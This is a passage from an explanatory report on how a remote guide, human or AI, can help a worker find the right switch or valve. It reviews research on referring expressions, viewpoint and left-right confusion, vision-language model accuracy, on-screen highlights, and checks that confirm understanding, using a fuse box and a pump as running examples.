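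Mobile phones have removed much of the walking between the phone and the equipment. But a person at a fuse box in a dark cupboard may need one hand for the phone and the other for a torch, and will have to put one down to touch a switch. In one of the calls, a customer who had to put down the phone to follow the advice didn't answer a question, and the operator tried "Is it?" and then "Hello?" before getting a yes. During such a silence, the guide cannot tell whether the person is searching, confused or already doing something.

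### A model of the customer's own machine

O'Neill and colleagues (2005) proposed showing the customer and the operator the same 3D model of the machine, the customer on the machine's own screen and the operator on a computer. Sensors inside the machine would keep the model up to date, so that when the customer opened a door, it would open in the model too. Either person could indicate a part, and the operator could demonstrate an action, such as lifting a handle and sliding out a toner cartridge.

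The customer would also talk to the operator through the machine, and so would no longer have to walk to a phone. Castellani and colleagues later described a version with a headset and a button on the machine's screen for placing the call. The machine would send its serial number and records of its recent use. The operator could turn the model to view it from other angles and switch on small lights on the real machine to mark a part.

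O'Neill and colleagues (2005) preferred a model of the copier to video partly because people using video had often been unsure which parts of the scene their partner could see, as in the bicycle repairs. They also expected that a large copier would need too many fixed cameras, and that with a movable camera the operator would have to keep telling the customer where to aim it. The model needed only the sensors and screens that newer machines already had.

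The researchers later built the system. *Mixed reality for supporting office devices troubleshooting* (2011) describes it as a virtual model of the machine that includes status data from the real machine's internal sensors. In *From ethnographic study to mixed reality*, O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues report a test in which operators and customers could use the model to direct their attention to the same thing, and found it useful. The result is encouraging for the basic idea, but it doesn't establish how many wrong parts the model would prevent compared with an ordinary call.

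The model can show only what the sensors detect. In the call about smudges, it would have helped the customer find the xerographic module, but the operator would still have had to ask what the smudges looked like. O'Neill and colleagues (2005) left open whether it could convey the quality of a copy. People may also assume that the system has more information than it does. When Castellani and colleagues put a searchable help system on the machine's screen, users expected it to detect which doors were open and to offer only remedies that suited that machine. A worker who assumes this of a guide may not mention something that the guide cannot detect.

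An ordinary fuse box has no such sensors. A photograph of the worker's own box can provide some of what the model did, because it shows that particular box and both the worker and the guide can look at it. But the photograph won't change when the worker turns off a switch, so the guide needs a new photograph or a spoken report after each action.

### When the guide perceives a different scene

The guide and the worker may perceive different objects in the same picture. Joyce Chai's research group has studied this problem in conversations between people and robots.

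In *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue* (2012), Liu, Fang and Chai showed two people different versions of the same scene of household objects. One saw an ordinary image, and the other saw a degraded version based on a computer vision program's output. They had to agree on which object was which by talking.

The researchers then tested a program that worked out which objects the speakers meant. It built one network from the described objects, their features and their relative positions, built another from the objects that the vision program had detected, and looked for the best overall match between the two. Because it didn't require every detail to agree, it could recover from errors. It identified 66 percent of the references correctly even though the vision program had misrecognised 84.7 percent of the objects. Today's vision models recognise household objects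 far better than that, so the percentages are out of date. The method still suggests that a guide would benefit from collecting more than one feature of each object. A guide that misreads a 6 as a 16 may still find the right switch if it also knows that the switch is third from the end and next to the one marked "bathroom".

In *Collaborative effort towards common ground in situated human-robot dialogue* (2014), Chai and colleagues found that when a robot made little effort to establish common ground, people could wrongly believe that they and the robot understood each other. Chai and colleagues concluded that a robot should make an extra effort to let its partner know how it represents the scene.

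An AI looking at the fuse box through a camera should therefore tell the worker what it has found before relying on it. If it says "I can see eleven switches, and one of them is marked 'kitchen'", a worker who counts twelve switches and two kitchen labels knows to speak up. The same worker would have no reason to object if the AI said only "Okay, I can see your fuse box."

### What to ask at the fuse box

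No study has tested a set of questions for fuse boxes, but the calls suggest a sensible order for asking them when the guide has only speech. The guide should first find out whether the worker is at the box with the phone, because someone in another room will answer from memory. An AI guide must also ask questions readily, which some models don't do.

1. What make and model is the box? The worker can usually read this from the front. It tells the guide which manual or diagram to consult, and so what to expect, but it can't reveal how an electrician wired this particular house.

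2. How is it laid out? The guide needs the number of rows, the number of switches in each, and the position of any switch that looks different from the others. It should also ask whether a hinged lid hides any of them, given what happened with the copier's second door.

3. What do the labels say? The worker should read all of them in order, including numbers and blanks. "Is there one marked 'kitchen'?" invites a yes from a person who has stopped at the first match. Reading along the whole row brings out both kitchen switches, along with the 6 and the 32 that distinguish them.

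4. What differs from the manual? The guide can describe what it expects ("the main switch should be at the left-hand end") and ask whether that is what the worker sees. It should also ask whether any switches are already off and whether the worker has tried anything. Castellani and colleagues found that customers grew frustrated when experts had them repeat steps they had already taken, and at a fuse box an earlier attempt may have changed which switches are on.

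5. What can the worker reach? They need to be able to touch the switches safely, with enough light to read the labels and a free hand. They don't need to reach anything behind the screwed-on cover, where there may be live parts, and the guide should tell them to leave it in place.

A worker who wants to get on with the job may resent having to read twelve labels aloud. If they can send a sharp photograph, the guide can answer most of the second and third questions itself and read its list back for the worker to correct. It still has to ask about anything the photograph can't show, such as a switch someone has already tried or a label the tenant knows is wrong.

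## Choosing a description the person can use

Once the guide has a list of the switches, it needs to describe one of them so that the worker can find it. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) sets out a simple method for choosing the words. Dale and Reiter designed it for a program that already has a complete and correct list of the objects, which a remote guide rarely has.

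### What makes a description usable

Dale and Reiter require every feature in a description to be true of the object meant. For each other object the listener might consider, at least one feature must be false. The listener must also know, or easily perceive, that both conditions hold. "The kitchen switch" is true of the switch for the ceiling light, but it doesn't rule out the socket switch, which has the same label.

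A description can meet the first two conditions and still be useless. Dale and Reiter repeat an example in which a woman on a bus tells a stranger to get off one stop before she does. That picks out exactly one stop, but the stranger can't tell which one until the bus has left it. They also warn against mentioning a component's manufacturer if the listener would have to take the component apart to find out.

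Cohen's *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication* (1984) treats a description as something the listener turns into a plan of action. A person asked for "the magnetic screwdriver" may have to hold several screwdrivers against a piece of iron to find it. At a fuse box, "the switch for the ceiling light" fits only one switch, but if the labels don't show which, the worker can find it only by turning switches off. The guide should choose features that the worker can check by looking.

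### The incremental algorithm

The algorithm takes the referent, a list of distractors, and a list of attributes (such as colour), which it works through in order of preference. The order depends on what people find easy to use in that setting. For a system that wrote help texts about complex electronic machinery, Dale and Reiter looked at the equipment and put the type of object first, then colour, then label.

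1. Take the next attribute and find the referent's value for it, such as "black" for colour. Start with an everyday word ("dog" rather than "chihuahua") and use a more specific one only if the listener knows it and it rules out more distractors.
2. Find which of the remaining distractors this value rules out. A distractor counts only if the listener knows or can easily see that the value doesn't fit it.
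3. If the value rules out at least one distractor, keep it and cross those distractors off. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Stop when no distractors remain, and add the type of object if it is missing, because the description needs a noun. If the attributes run out first, report failure.

Suppose the twelve switches are in two rows of six, the worker is looking at the top row, and the AI means switch 4.

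| Position | Colour | Rating | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 100 | Main switch |
| 2 | Black | 32 | Cooker |
| 3 | Black | 32 | Kitchen |
| 4 | Black | 6 | Kitchen |
| 5 | Black | 6 | Bathroom |
| 6 | Black | 16 | Water heater |

If we add rating and position to the end of Dale and Reiter's list for machinery, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Attribute | Value for switch 4 | Distractors it newly rules out | Result |
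|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Switch | None | Left out for now |
| Colour | Black | 1 | Kept |
| Label | Kitchen | 2, 5 and 6 | Kept |
| Rating | 6 | 3 | Kept |
| Position | Fourth | None left to rule out | Not tried |

The algorithm then adds the noun, which gives "the black kitchen switch with the 6 on it".

"Black" is unnecessary. It ruled out only the main switch, which "kitchen" would also have ruled out, but the algorithm never removes a feature once it has been added. Putting label ahead of colour would produce "the kitchen switch with the 6 on it", and putting position first would produce "the fourth switch".

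The choice of description also depends on what the listener knows. An electrician can tell a circuit breaker from a main switch, so "breaker" rules out switch 1 at the first step. Colour then rules out nothing further, so the AI leaves it out and says "the kitchen breaker with the 6 on it". For a tenant who doesn't know the difference, the AI keeps the noun "switch".

Dale and Reiter had two reasons for tolerating an extra word. First, no known method finds the shortest possible description quickly in every case, though this hardly matters for a dozen switches. Second, people use unnecessary words themselves. They may say "the white bird" where "the bird" would do, perhaps because colour is quicker to see than the kind of animal.

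An extra word can still mislead. Dale and Reiter imagine telling someone to sit by "the brown wooden table" in a room with only one table. The listener may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. Similarly, a worker who hears "the black kitchen switch" may start looking for a kitchen switch in another colour.

### Where the method fails at a distance

Suppose the worker skipped switch 3 when reading out the labels, or the camera cut it off. The algorithm then uses colour to rule out switch 1 and label to rule out the other three, and stops with "the black kitchen switch", which fits both kitchen switches. It reports failure when it can't exclude a distractor on its list, but when a distractor is missing from the list, it stops too early and the guide's records don't show the error.

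An out-of-date label can send the worker to the wrong switch. For example, the guide may be using an old plan that marks switch 4 "kitchen", though somebody has since relabelled the switch "hall". The worker sees only one switch marked "kitchen", which feeds the sockets, and has no reason to hesitate. Mentioning the 6 on switch 4 would expose the problem, because the switch marked "kitchen" has a 32. But if the plan and the box have the same wrong label, only testing the circuit will reveal the mistake.

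The worker may also be unable to use a feature that the guide has recorded correctly. Dale and Reiter's system assumed that its users could see every attribute on the list, which they admit may not be true in general. In a transcript they looked at of two people assembling garden furniture, the written instructions mentioned "the lag screw", and one person often had to explain to the other that this meant the long screw.

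The same instructions gave exact sizes, such as a 3¼-inch bolt, while the two people said "the long bolt". "Long" is easier to use, but it means long compared with the other bolts. A guide without information about the other bolts on the table can't reliably identify the long one.

Bradley Goodman found similar trouble in conversations where one person explained to another how to assemble a toy water pump. *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures* (Goodman, 1986) identifies the speaker's descriptions as a principal source of the problem. For a given listener, a description could be imprecise, confused, ambiguous or too specific, and the listener could also interpret it in the wrong context. Dale and Reiter cite Goodman's point about "the magenta plug", which is too specific to help a person who can't tell magenta from maroon.

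Listeners in these conversations often found the right part even when the description fitted nothing in front of them. Goodman wrote a program that imitated this by relaxing the details the speaker was most likely to have got wrong. This tolerance helps when there is only one plausible part, but it can hide an error from a remote guide. If a worker hears "the kitchen switch with the 6 on it" and notices only the one with a 32, they may assume the guide misread the number. The guide should say that every detail has to match, and ask the worker to stop if one doesn't.

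### Finding the part before acting on it

Cohen's study, whose results Clark and Brennan attribute to the effort of taking turns, also used a toy water pump. It had 25 pairs of students, five in each of five arrangements, including telephone and linked keyboards. The expert in each pair practised with the pump the day before, then instructed an apprentice who had not been told what the task was. Partners using the telephone or keyboards were in different rooms.

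In Cohen's study, trained observers classified the experts' requests. On the telephone, 35 percent of 288 requests were for the apprentice to identify a part or say whether they had done so. At the keyboard, 10 percent of 134 requests were of this kind. Experts made roughly 70 requests to assemble something in each medium.

Four of the five experts on the telephone introduced at least nine of the twelve parts by first asking the apprentice to find them, and none of the five at the keyboard did, so the difference was not due to one or two talkative experts. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

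One expert, guiding an apprentice by telephone, described the parts in instalments. The expert mentioned "a thing called a plunger", described its red handle, green bottom and blue lid, and waited for an "OK". The expert then asked about a small blue cap they had discussed earlier and, after a "yeah", told the apprentice to put it over a hole in the side of the tube. After another "yeah", the expert added that this was the hole nearest the red handle, which they had already identified.

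Another expert, typing at a keyboard, told the apprentice to put a quarter-inch "post" into "the loosely fitting hole". The apprentice didn't understand, so the expert described the post again as the red piece with four tiny projections. For the next part, the expert asked "See the clear elbow tube?" before saying where it went. Once things were going well again, the expert went back to naming the part and the action together. Cohen compares this to a driver changing gear. At a fuse box, a guide should check that the person has found the right part before saying what to do with it, without waiting for a mistake first.

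These results show how people give instructions, but not that asking the worker to find the part first prevents errors. Cohen mentions an unpublished analysis by Fertig that found no significant difference between speech and typing in how often misunderstandings occurred. With so few pairs, the analysis could easily have missed a difference, and speech differs from typing in other ways. The main reason to ask first is still that the worker can't carry out an action they haven't heard yet.

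Even without a voice link, a guide can ask the worker to find a part before asking them to do anything with it. Cohen notes that experts who wrote instructions, and could get no reply, also often made finding the part a separate step. A guide can do the same in a text message, although the worker may read ahead and act before replying.

The guide can also direct the worker's attention to the right area before describing the part. Dale and Reiter call this navigation, and distinguish it from information that picks one object out from its neighbours. In "the black power supply in the equipment rack", the listener learns where to look from "in the equipment rack", and "black" excludes the white power supply beside it.

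At the fuse box, the guide could first ask the worker to look at the top row and find the switch marked "bathroom". Once the worker has found it, the guide can ask for the switch next to it that is marked "kitchen" and has a small 6. Six of the twelve switches are in the top row, and only two of those are next to "bathroom". The "kitchen" label rules out the other one, which is for the water heater.

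This description contains more than the minimum, and the extra detail is useful. The socket switch is marked 32 instead of 6, but a worker who misreads the number can still reject it because it is not next to "bathroom". Adding "black" would not help in this way, because both kitchen switches are black. A second feature is worth adding if it would exclude the most dangerous distractor by itself. But a landmark can be wrong too, so the guide should ask the worker to confirm it before going on.

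### How AI models describe objects

A vision-language model can describe an object directly from a picture, without a table of attributes. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*. They marked an object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked several models for a description that would single it out. People then read the description and tried to click on the object in the unmarked photograph.

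The best model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. People found the object from 59.8 percent of its descriptions, compared with 92.2 percent of spoken descriptions by other people and 89.3 percent of written ones.

Most of this gap came from distractors, which are other objects of the same kind in the photograph. GPT-4o's descriptions worked 83.3 percent of the time without distractors but only 48.1 percent of the time with them. Spoken human descriptions fell only from 93.5 to 91.7 percent. A row of switches is much closer to the case with distractors.

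Across all the photographs, people reported more than one match for 24 percent of GPT-4o's descriptions and clicked on the wrong object for 12 percent. The wrong clicks are more worrying for remote guidance. Workers who see several matches can ask which one the guide means, but they have no reason to ask if they see only one match and it is wrong.

The model also used far too many words. Even in descriptions that worked, 89.8 percent of GPT-4o's words didn't help identify the object, compared with under 10 percent of people's words. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to be brief, the share of unhelpful words fell to 52.8 percent, but the success rate also fell, to 51.7 percent. Some of the models' descriptions began by saying that the object was in the red box, a mark the listeners couldn't see.

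People and models also preferred different features. Ma and colleagues made simple pictures of two objects in which "left", "smaller", "lighter" or "square" would each have been enough to identify one of them. People favoured position slightly over size, and were more likely to mention a feature if it stood out more. The models, three versions of the open model LLaVA, were much less affected by how obvious a feature was and tended to omit position. A guide can't simply copy the human preference for position, because "left" can mean different things to a guide and a worker.

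Training can change these habits. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model to predict where a listener would look after each word. They rewarded Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for words that moved the predicted gaze towards the object. For comparison, they trained other versions of Molmo only on whether a simulated listener ended up at the right place. People then heard the descriptions read aloud and clicked on what they thought was meant.

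| Source of the description | Objects found | Average words | Average seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewarded only for the final outcome | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Rewarded if the predicted gaze ever reached the object | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded as the predicted gaze moved closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |

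Gaze training made descriptions either much shorter or somewhat more successful, but no version of the model was best on both measures. For one picture, the model without gaze training produced a description of a white bowl with a red border, the sauce in it and its place in the corner. The version with the shortest descriptions produced only "Bottom-left", while a person had said "bowl on bottom left". Wright and Suhr examined 50 examples more closely and found that gaze training reduced redundancy but made more descriptions ambiguous.

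If these were the only choices for a fuse box, the longest descriptions in the table would be best, because finding the right switch matters more than saving a few seconds. The human results show that a good description can be both short and reliable. But in both studies the listener heard or read a single description and could not reply, so the failure rates don't measure how often a conversation would end with the wrong object.

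In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described 12 baskets by text chat to people who could reply and had to pick them out from 16. The baskets had no ordinary names that would tell them apart. In the first round, people working with the model placed about 85 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent for pairs of people. The model was therefore about as good as a person at first descriptions of similar objects, but conversations with the model took twice as many words. Its accuracy fell when it had to describe the same baskets again.

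Zeng and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning so that it would answer quickly, and OpenAI has since released more capable models. The tasks also differ too much for the 85 percent to measure progress since GPT-4o.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, the one giving directions put long descriptions into a single turn, whereas people usually give them in instalments. Software outside the model could compare a draft description with the list of known switches, reject it if it also fits another switch, and then send the landmark and the part in separate turns. None of these studies tested such a system, and it would still miss a switch that was never on the list.

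## Using left and right, pointing and on-screen highlights

At the fuse box, "the fourth switch from the left" is safe because the worker and the phone's camera both face the switches from the front. With other equipment, the AI and the worker may see it from different sides. Suppose a worker has to close one of two identical valves on a pump in the middle of a boiler room. One valve is at the end near the window, and the other is at the end near the door. The worker stands behind the pump, and their phone is on a shelf in front of it with its camera facing them. The AI tells them to close the left valve.

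Which valve that is depends on the frame of reference, the viewpoint or axis that gives "left" its meaning.

| Frame of reference | Which valve is "the left valve" |
|---|---|
| The speaker's (the AI's camera picture) | The one near the door |
| The listener's (the worker's own left) | The one near the window |
| The object's own (the pump's left side) | Either, depending on how the manufacturer names the sides |
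| The room's | Neither, because the room has no left, but "the valve near the window" is the same valve for everyone |

The pump's own left is uncertain because people name the sides of objects in two ways. The left headlight of a car is on the left of a driver facing forwards, but the left door of a cupboard is on the left of someone standing in front of it. The left valve is the one near the window if the pump's sides are named in the manual like a car's, or the one near the door if they are named like a cupboard's.

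### Whose left people mean

Speakers sometimes use their own viewpoint and sometimes their listener's. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Michael Schober, speakers used their own viewpoint less often when listeners could not immediately say whether they had understood. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, describe the opposite result, that speakers adapted more to a real partner than to an imagined one, but this conflicts with the abstract of Schober's paper. They also cite a later study by Schober in which speakers adapted more to partners with weaker spatial abilities.

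Taking someone else's viewpoint requires effort. Schober (1995), in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, varied the angle between the two people's views and concluded that the difficulty comes from leaving one's own viewpoint, regardless of the angle. But the angle mattered in *The conversational partner's perspective affects spatial memory and descriptions*, where speakers used their partner's viewpoint more often at 90 degrees and their own more often at 135 degrees, the angle at which descriptions were hardest. An AI guide has good reason to make this effort itself, since the worker is already busy with the pump.

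The worker also has to guess which viewpoint the guide is using. Loy and Demberg tested this with a picture of a table seen from above. Each participant's avatar was on one side, and their partner's avatar sometimes sat opposite. A recorded voice asked for one of two identical objects, such as "the stapler on the right". Participants couldn't reply to the voice, which some believed was another person and others believed was a computer program.

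| Words and supposed partner | Mostly used their own viewpoint | Mostly used the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, person | 81% | 13% |
| Left or right, computer | 89% | 9% |
| Front or back, person | 8% | 86% |
| Front or back, computer | 31% | 64% |

Similar listeners therefore use different viewpoints for different words. If an AI across the table always used the worker's viewpoint, about one listener in ten would misunderstand "right", and most would misunderstand "front". No single unspoken rule would work for both words. Adding "your", as in "the valve on your left", makes the viewpoint clear.

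People's expectations of computers also seem to have changed. In an earlier version of this experiment, Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011, *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*) found that many listeners took their partner's viewpoint even though it was harder. Loy and Demberg report that those listeners did so more often for a supposed computer than for a person, the opposite of the newer result. In a further experiment, Loy and Demberg found that more than half of the listeners kept to their own viewpoint with a computer that seemed modern, compared with 38 percent for one that seemed basic. They attribute this to people now expecting a capable machine to do the adapting. They collected the left-and-right data in 2021, before people had today's voice assistants, so the proportions may have changed since.

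### Can a model work out the worker's left?

"On your left" helps only if the AI knows which side is the worker's left. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, tested this kind of skill in realistic 3D rooms. A speaker and a listener saw the same three balls from different places. One ball looked blue to the speaker, but all three looked red to the listener. The speaker wrote one description of where the blue ball was, and the listener clicked on a ball without being able to ask questions.

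When one person described a ball and another had to pick it out, the pairs succeeded in 87.6 percent of 1,485 scenes. Human listeners chose the right ball 64.9 percent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and 55.7 percent when LLaVA-1.5 did. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Models also did worse than people as listeners. The best one identified 69.2 percent of the balls that people described.

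People often described where the ball was in relation to themselves or the listener ("closest to me", "on your left"), while the models relied more on furniture and other objects. Only 61.2 percent of LLaVA's descriptions of this second kind led to the right ball. A doorway stays in the same place whoever is looking, which should make it a safer reference point, but the model still has to describe the ball's position relative to it correctly.

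Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA on 200 of its own descriptions, using the balls that human listeners had chosen. The model's success rate rose from 58.9 to 69.3 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's. Among the descriptions they checked by hand, the share that referred to the listener's position rose from 3.2 to 20.6 percent.

More recent tests isolate the change of viewpoint. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a room from above, with a person in it and a letter or number on the floor. GPT-4o correctly answered whether the symbol was on the person's left or right 78 percent of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but only 19 percent of the time when the person faced roughly the opposite way. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was mostly answering from its own viewpoint.

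A harder question asked which of two symbols the person saw on a given side, and how it looked from there. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 77 percent of the time when the two views differed by less than 45 degrees, but only 27 percent between 90 and 135 degrees and 31 percent beyond that. On some of the simpler questions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini did better when the views matched or were opposite than at angles in between. A model would produce that pattern if it had learned to swap left and right for a person facing it, without working out what the person sees.

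The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. A designer can test a newer model by placing a camera at several angles to a worker and asking the model which object is on the worker's left. Diagonal angles matter most, because a model that only swaps left and right would pass with the camera directly opposite the worker.

*AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same bias in small open models. In its example, a sofa faces the camera, so a plant on the sofa's own right appears to its left in the picture. Models tend to answer based on the picture. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) attributes this kind of error to a strong bias toward the camera view. Chen and colleagues trained models to describe the plant's position from both viewpoints. A guide could work out both descriptions before it speaks, and avoid "left" when they differ.

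### Pointing from another room

Someone standing next to the worker could avoid all of this by pointing at the valve, if the worker can see the hand, the valve and how the two line up. People also use their hands to show things that are hard to describe, such as the angle at which a part goes in.

The researchers who studied the bicycle repairs later gave remote helpers ways to gesture over video. In *Gestures Over Video Streams to Support Remote Collaboration on Physical Tasks* (Fussell, Setlock and colleagues, 2004), pairs of students built parts of a large toy robot. A fixed camera filmed the work area from behind the worker's right side, and the worker saw the same picture on a monitor. In one experiment, with 48 pairs, the helper could place a pink circle on the video with a mouse. In the other, with 28 pairs, the helper could draw on the video with a pen.

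| Experiment | What the helper had | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A place beside the worker | 6.50 |
| Cursor | Video and a cursor | 8.49 |
| Cursor | Video alone | 8.57 |
| Drawing | Video and drawings that vanished after 3 seconds | 6.57 |
| Drawing | Video and drawings that the helper had to erase | 7.41 |
| Drawing | Video alone | 7.99 |

The cursor saved no measurable time, although pairs said it made objects easier to identify. Drawings that vanished on their own saved almost a minute and a half. Drawings that the helper had to erase did not reliably save time compared with video alone.

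Drawing helped and the cursor didn't, which is odd because three-quarters of the drawings just pointed at objects or places. Fussell and colleagues think the other quarter made the difference by showing angles and directions. A ring around a piece may also be easier to see than a cursor, but they think this explanation is less likely because nobody complained about the cursor. A third explanation is that the cursor did speed up finding the piece, but finding pieces takes up too little of the task to affect the total time. If so, the cursor would be more useful than the total times show for a guide whose main worry is a wrong-object error.

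The experiments also don't resolve the pump problem, because their camera stood on the worker's side. The picture looked much like what the worker saw, and Fussell and colleagues noticed no trouble in matching the two. At the pump, the camera is on the far side, so a ring around the valve on the left of the picture marks the valve on the worker's right. Because the valves are identical, the worker has to mentally rotate the picture to work out which one is ringed. A mark on a picture taken from the opposite side can therefore mislead in the same way as the word "left".

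### When the AI places the highlight

An AI guide can highlight an object on the user's screen. Gemini Live, Google's spoken assistant, gained this ability in August 2025 and uses it when the user shares the phone's camera. Google's *Gemini Live* announcement gives the example of finding the correct tool in a tool box. The highlight is either a white dot or a rectangle with everything else dimmed, according to Android Authority's *I took Gemini shopping with its new visual guidance* (2025). By the following summer, Google was also recommending the camera for repairs, with Lanquist (2026) suggesting in *Here's how to ask Gemini Live for help with anything you see* that users ask for step-by-step instructions.

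Guided Vision, which Google announced in September 2026 as coming soon, gives spoken help. Gemini describes what is in front of the camera and tells the user how to move the phone if an object is out of the picture or off-centre (Kay, 2026, *September Android Drop*). Google designed it for and with blind and low-vision people. In an example from Android Authority's *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026), a user asks for the oregano on a spice rack and the assistant directs them to it. Sighted workers could use the framing help too, for example when a second kitchen switch is just outside the picture. Google warns that the feature can make mistakes and that people shouldn't use it for navigation or to detect obstacles. Neither of its announcements includes an error rate.

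The assistant may highlight the wrong object. At the fuse box, it might say "the kitchen switch with the 6 on it" while highlighting the switch with the 32. Many workers would probably follow the highlight, since it needs no interpretation. The assistant should therefore give the object's label with every highlight and ask the worker to stop if the two don't match.

The highlight may also arrive late, and if the phone has moved since the assistant received the picture, it lands on whatever now occupies that part of the screen. Switches in many fuse boxes are only about 18 millimetres wide, so a small hand movement can shift the highlight to the neighbouring switch. The simplest remedy is to freeze the picture and highlight the switch there. Software can instead track the switch from frame to frame, but may lose it when a hand covers the row. The highlight should also disappear once the worker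 has acted, like the drawings that worked best in the robot experiment.

Sometimes the highlight box doesn't appear. In the shopping test, Android Authority's reporter found that highlights vanished when the phone's connection faltered. At a coffee shop, Gemini recommended and described a particular tumbler but never highlighted it, despite several requests. The reporter still knew from the description which tumbler Gemini meant, but a worker told only "this one" would not have known.

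### When the worker says "this one?"

Workers point too. A worker may rest a finger on a switch and ask "this one?", and the guide then has to work out from the picture which switch the finger is touching.

*MM-Conv* (Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 6.7 hours of virtual reality conversations in which one person described simulated apartments to another while equipment tracked their body, hands and gaze. The main speakers used 4,211 referring expressions, and almost half were pronouns such as "it" or "that", which shows how hard it can be to tell which object is meant.

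The researchers gave people and models a still picture from the speaker's viewpoint and asked them to find the object. The table shows results when the people and models also had the preceding conversation. The last column is for a two-step method, in which a language model rewrites the expression as a full description and the object detector GroundingDINO then looks for the object.

| Type of expression | People | Qwen2.5-VL, the best single model | Rewriting, then GroundingDINO |
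|---|---|---|---|
| Full description ("the black sofa in the corner") | 62.5% | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| Partial description ("the yellowish one") | 61.0% | 29.6% | 49.5% |
| Pronoun ("it") | 55.4% | 30.4% | 56.7% |

The columns for people and models are not strictly comparable. A person's click counted if it fell anywhere in a box around the object, while a model had to draw a box that closely matched the true one. The people also lacked the sound and movement that the original listener had, so someone in the room would do better than these figures. The people did best, at 73.2 percent, with full descriptions and no earlier conversation, which suggests that earlier conversation can distract when the description is already clear.

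Rewriting greatly improved results for pronouns. If two people have been discussing a picture on the wall, the language model can turn "it" into "the wall painting", which a detector can find. But this step uses only the text, so it can't identify the switch when a worker touches one they haven't mentioned and asks "this one?" Although the single models were given the picture, Deichler and colleagues found that they often picked out the pointing hand, or something near it, instead of the object it pointed at.

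Gaze is another possible clue, for workers who wear smart glasses. In *Look and Tell*, Deichler and Beskow (2025) recorded 25 people in a kitchen as they told a partner which ingredients a recipe needed, using smart glasses to track where the speakers looked. The researchers linked 92.5 percent of 2,707 mentions of objects to a moment when the speaker's gaze rested on something, and gaze and words overlapped by about a third of a second on average. They report that gaze came before the words in 41.1 percent of cases, but their definition of the time lag makes it hard to tell which came first. Either way, the order varied, so a guide could not rely on it.

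Finding the object in the video was often the harder part. Deichler and Beskow used Molmo to locate each object, but had to label 641 mentions by hand because the items were too small or looked too much alike, such as jars of sugar and flour. A row of switches has both problems. Newer models will locate more of these objects, but a glance that covers two neighbouring switches will still be ambiguous. The guide shouldn't answer "yes, that one" unless it is certain which switch the worker means.

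### What to use when viewpoints differ

No experiment has compared all these methods with the guide and worker on different sides of the same equipment, so the advice here is a judgement based on separate results.

If possible, the guide should ask the worker to pick up the phone and film the pump from where they are standing, so that the left of the picture is also the worker's left. This works only if the app doesn't mirror the image, as some do with a phone's front camera. The worker can also follow a highlight on that picture without having to turn it round mentally.

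If the camera can't be moved, the guide should use features that look the same from every side. A label or a colour is best if the worker can see it from behind the pump. The two valves are identical, so the guide needs a landmark. "The valve at the window end" works if the guide has identified the window correctly. In the rotated block puzzle, people also switched to other kinds of instruction when their views no longer matched.

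If the object has no usable label or landmark, the next choice is to highlight it on a still photograph taken from the worker's side and say in a few words what the highlight marks. "On your left" is reasonable when the AI knows where the worker is standing and which way they are facing. The AI should confirm this first, because the worker may turn round or walk to the other side of the pump while it is speaking. "In front of" and "behind" are worse choices for telling two valves apart, even when the worker's position is known, because listeners often interpret them from the speaker's point of view.

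## Checking that the person has found the right object

The worker at the fuse box puts a finger on one of the two kitchen switches and says "okay". The guide needs evidence of which switch they are touching before it tells them to turn it off. Clark and Brennan write that speakers cannot know they have been understood until their partner gives evidence of it. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that people look for positive evidence and don't just wait for an objection. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks how much Norman "gets off". The other man answers "only Friday and Monday", which shows that he took the question to be about time. If he had said six hundred pounds a month, the first man would have known at once that he had been misunderstood.

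The answer is good evidence because the worker would have answered differently if they had misunderstood. A guide can plan to get such evidence by using a discriminating check, a question or test whose answer would differ if the worker had the wrong object. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest by how well they distinguish the two kitchen switches.

| Evidence that the worker has the right switch | What the guide would get if the worker had the socket switch |
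|---|---|
| Silence | Silence |
| "Okay" | Usually "okay" |
| The guide's words repeated ("the kitchen switch") | The same words |
| The worker's own description ("the one beside the bathroom switch") | A different description, if the worker happens to mention something that differs |
| A number read from the switch ("6") | "32" |
| A finger on the switch, in clear view | A finger on the switch next to it |
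| The ceiling light goes out | The ceiling light stays on |

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) describes four things a listener has to do: attend to the speaker, make out the words, understand what they refer to, and consider doing what the speaker asks. Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones. A worker who repeats the instruction has made out the words, so formal read-back is useful on a bad line. But the worker may still have matched the words to the wrong switch. A worker who reads out the right number from the switch is normally looking at the right one.

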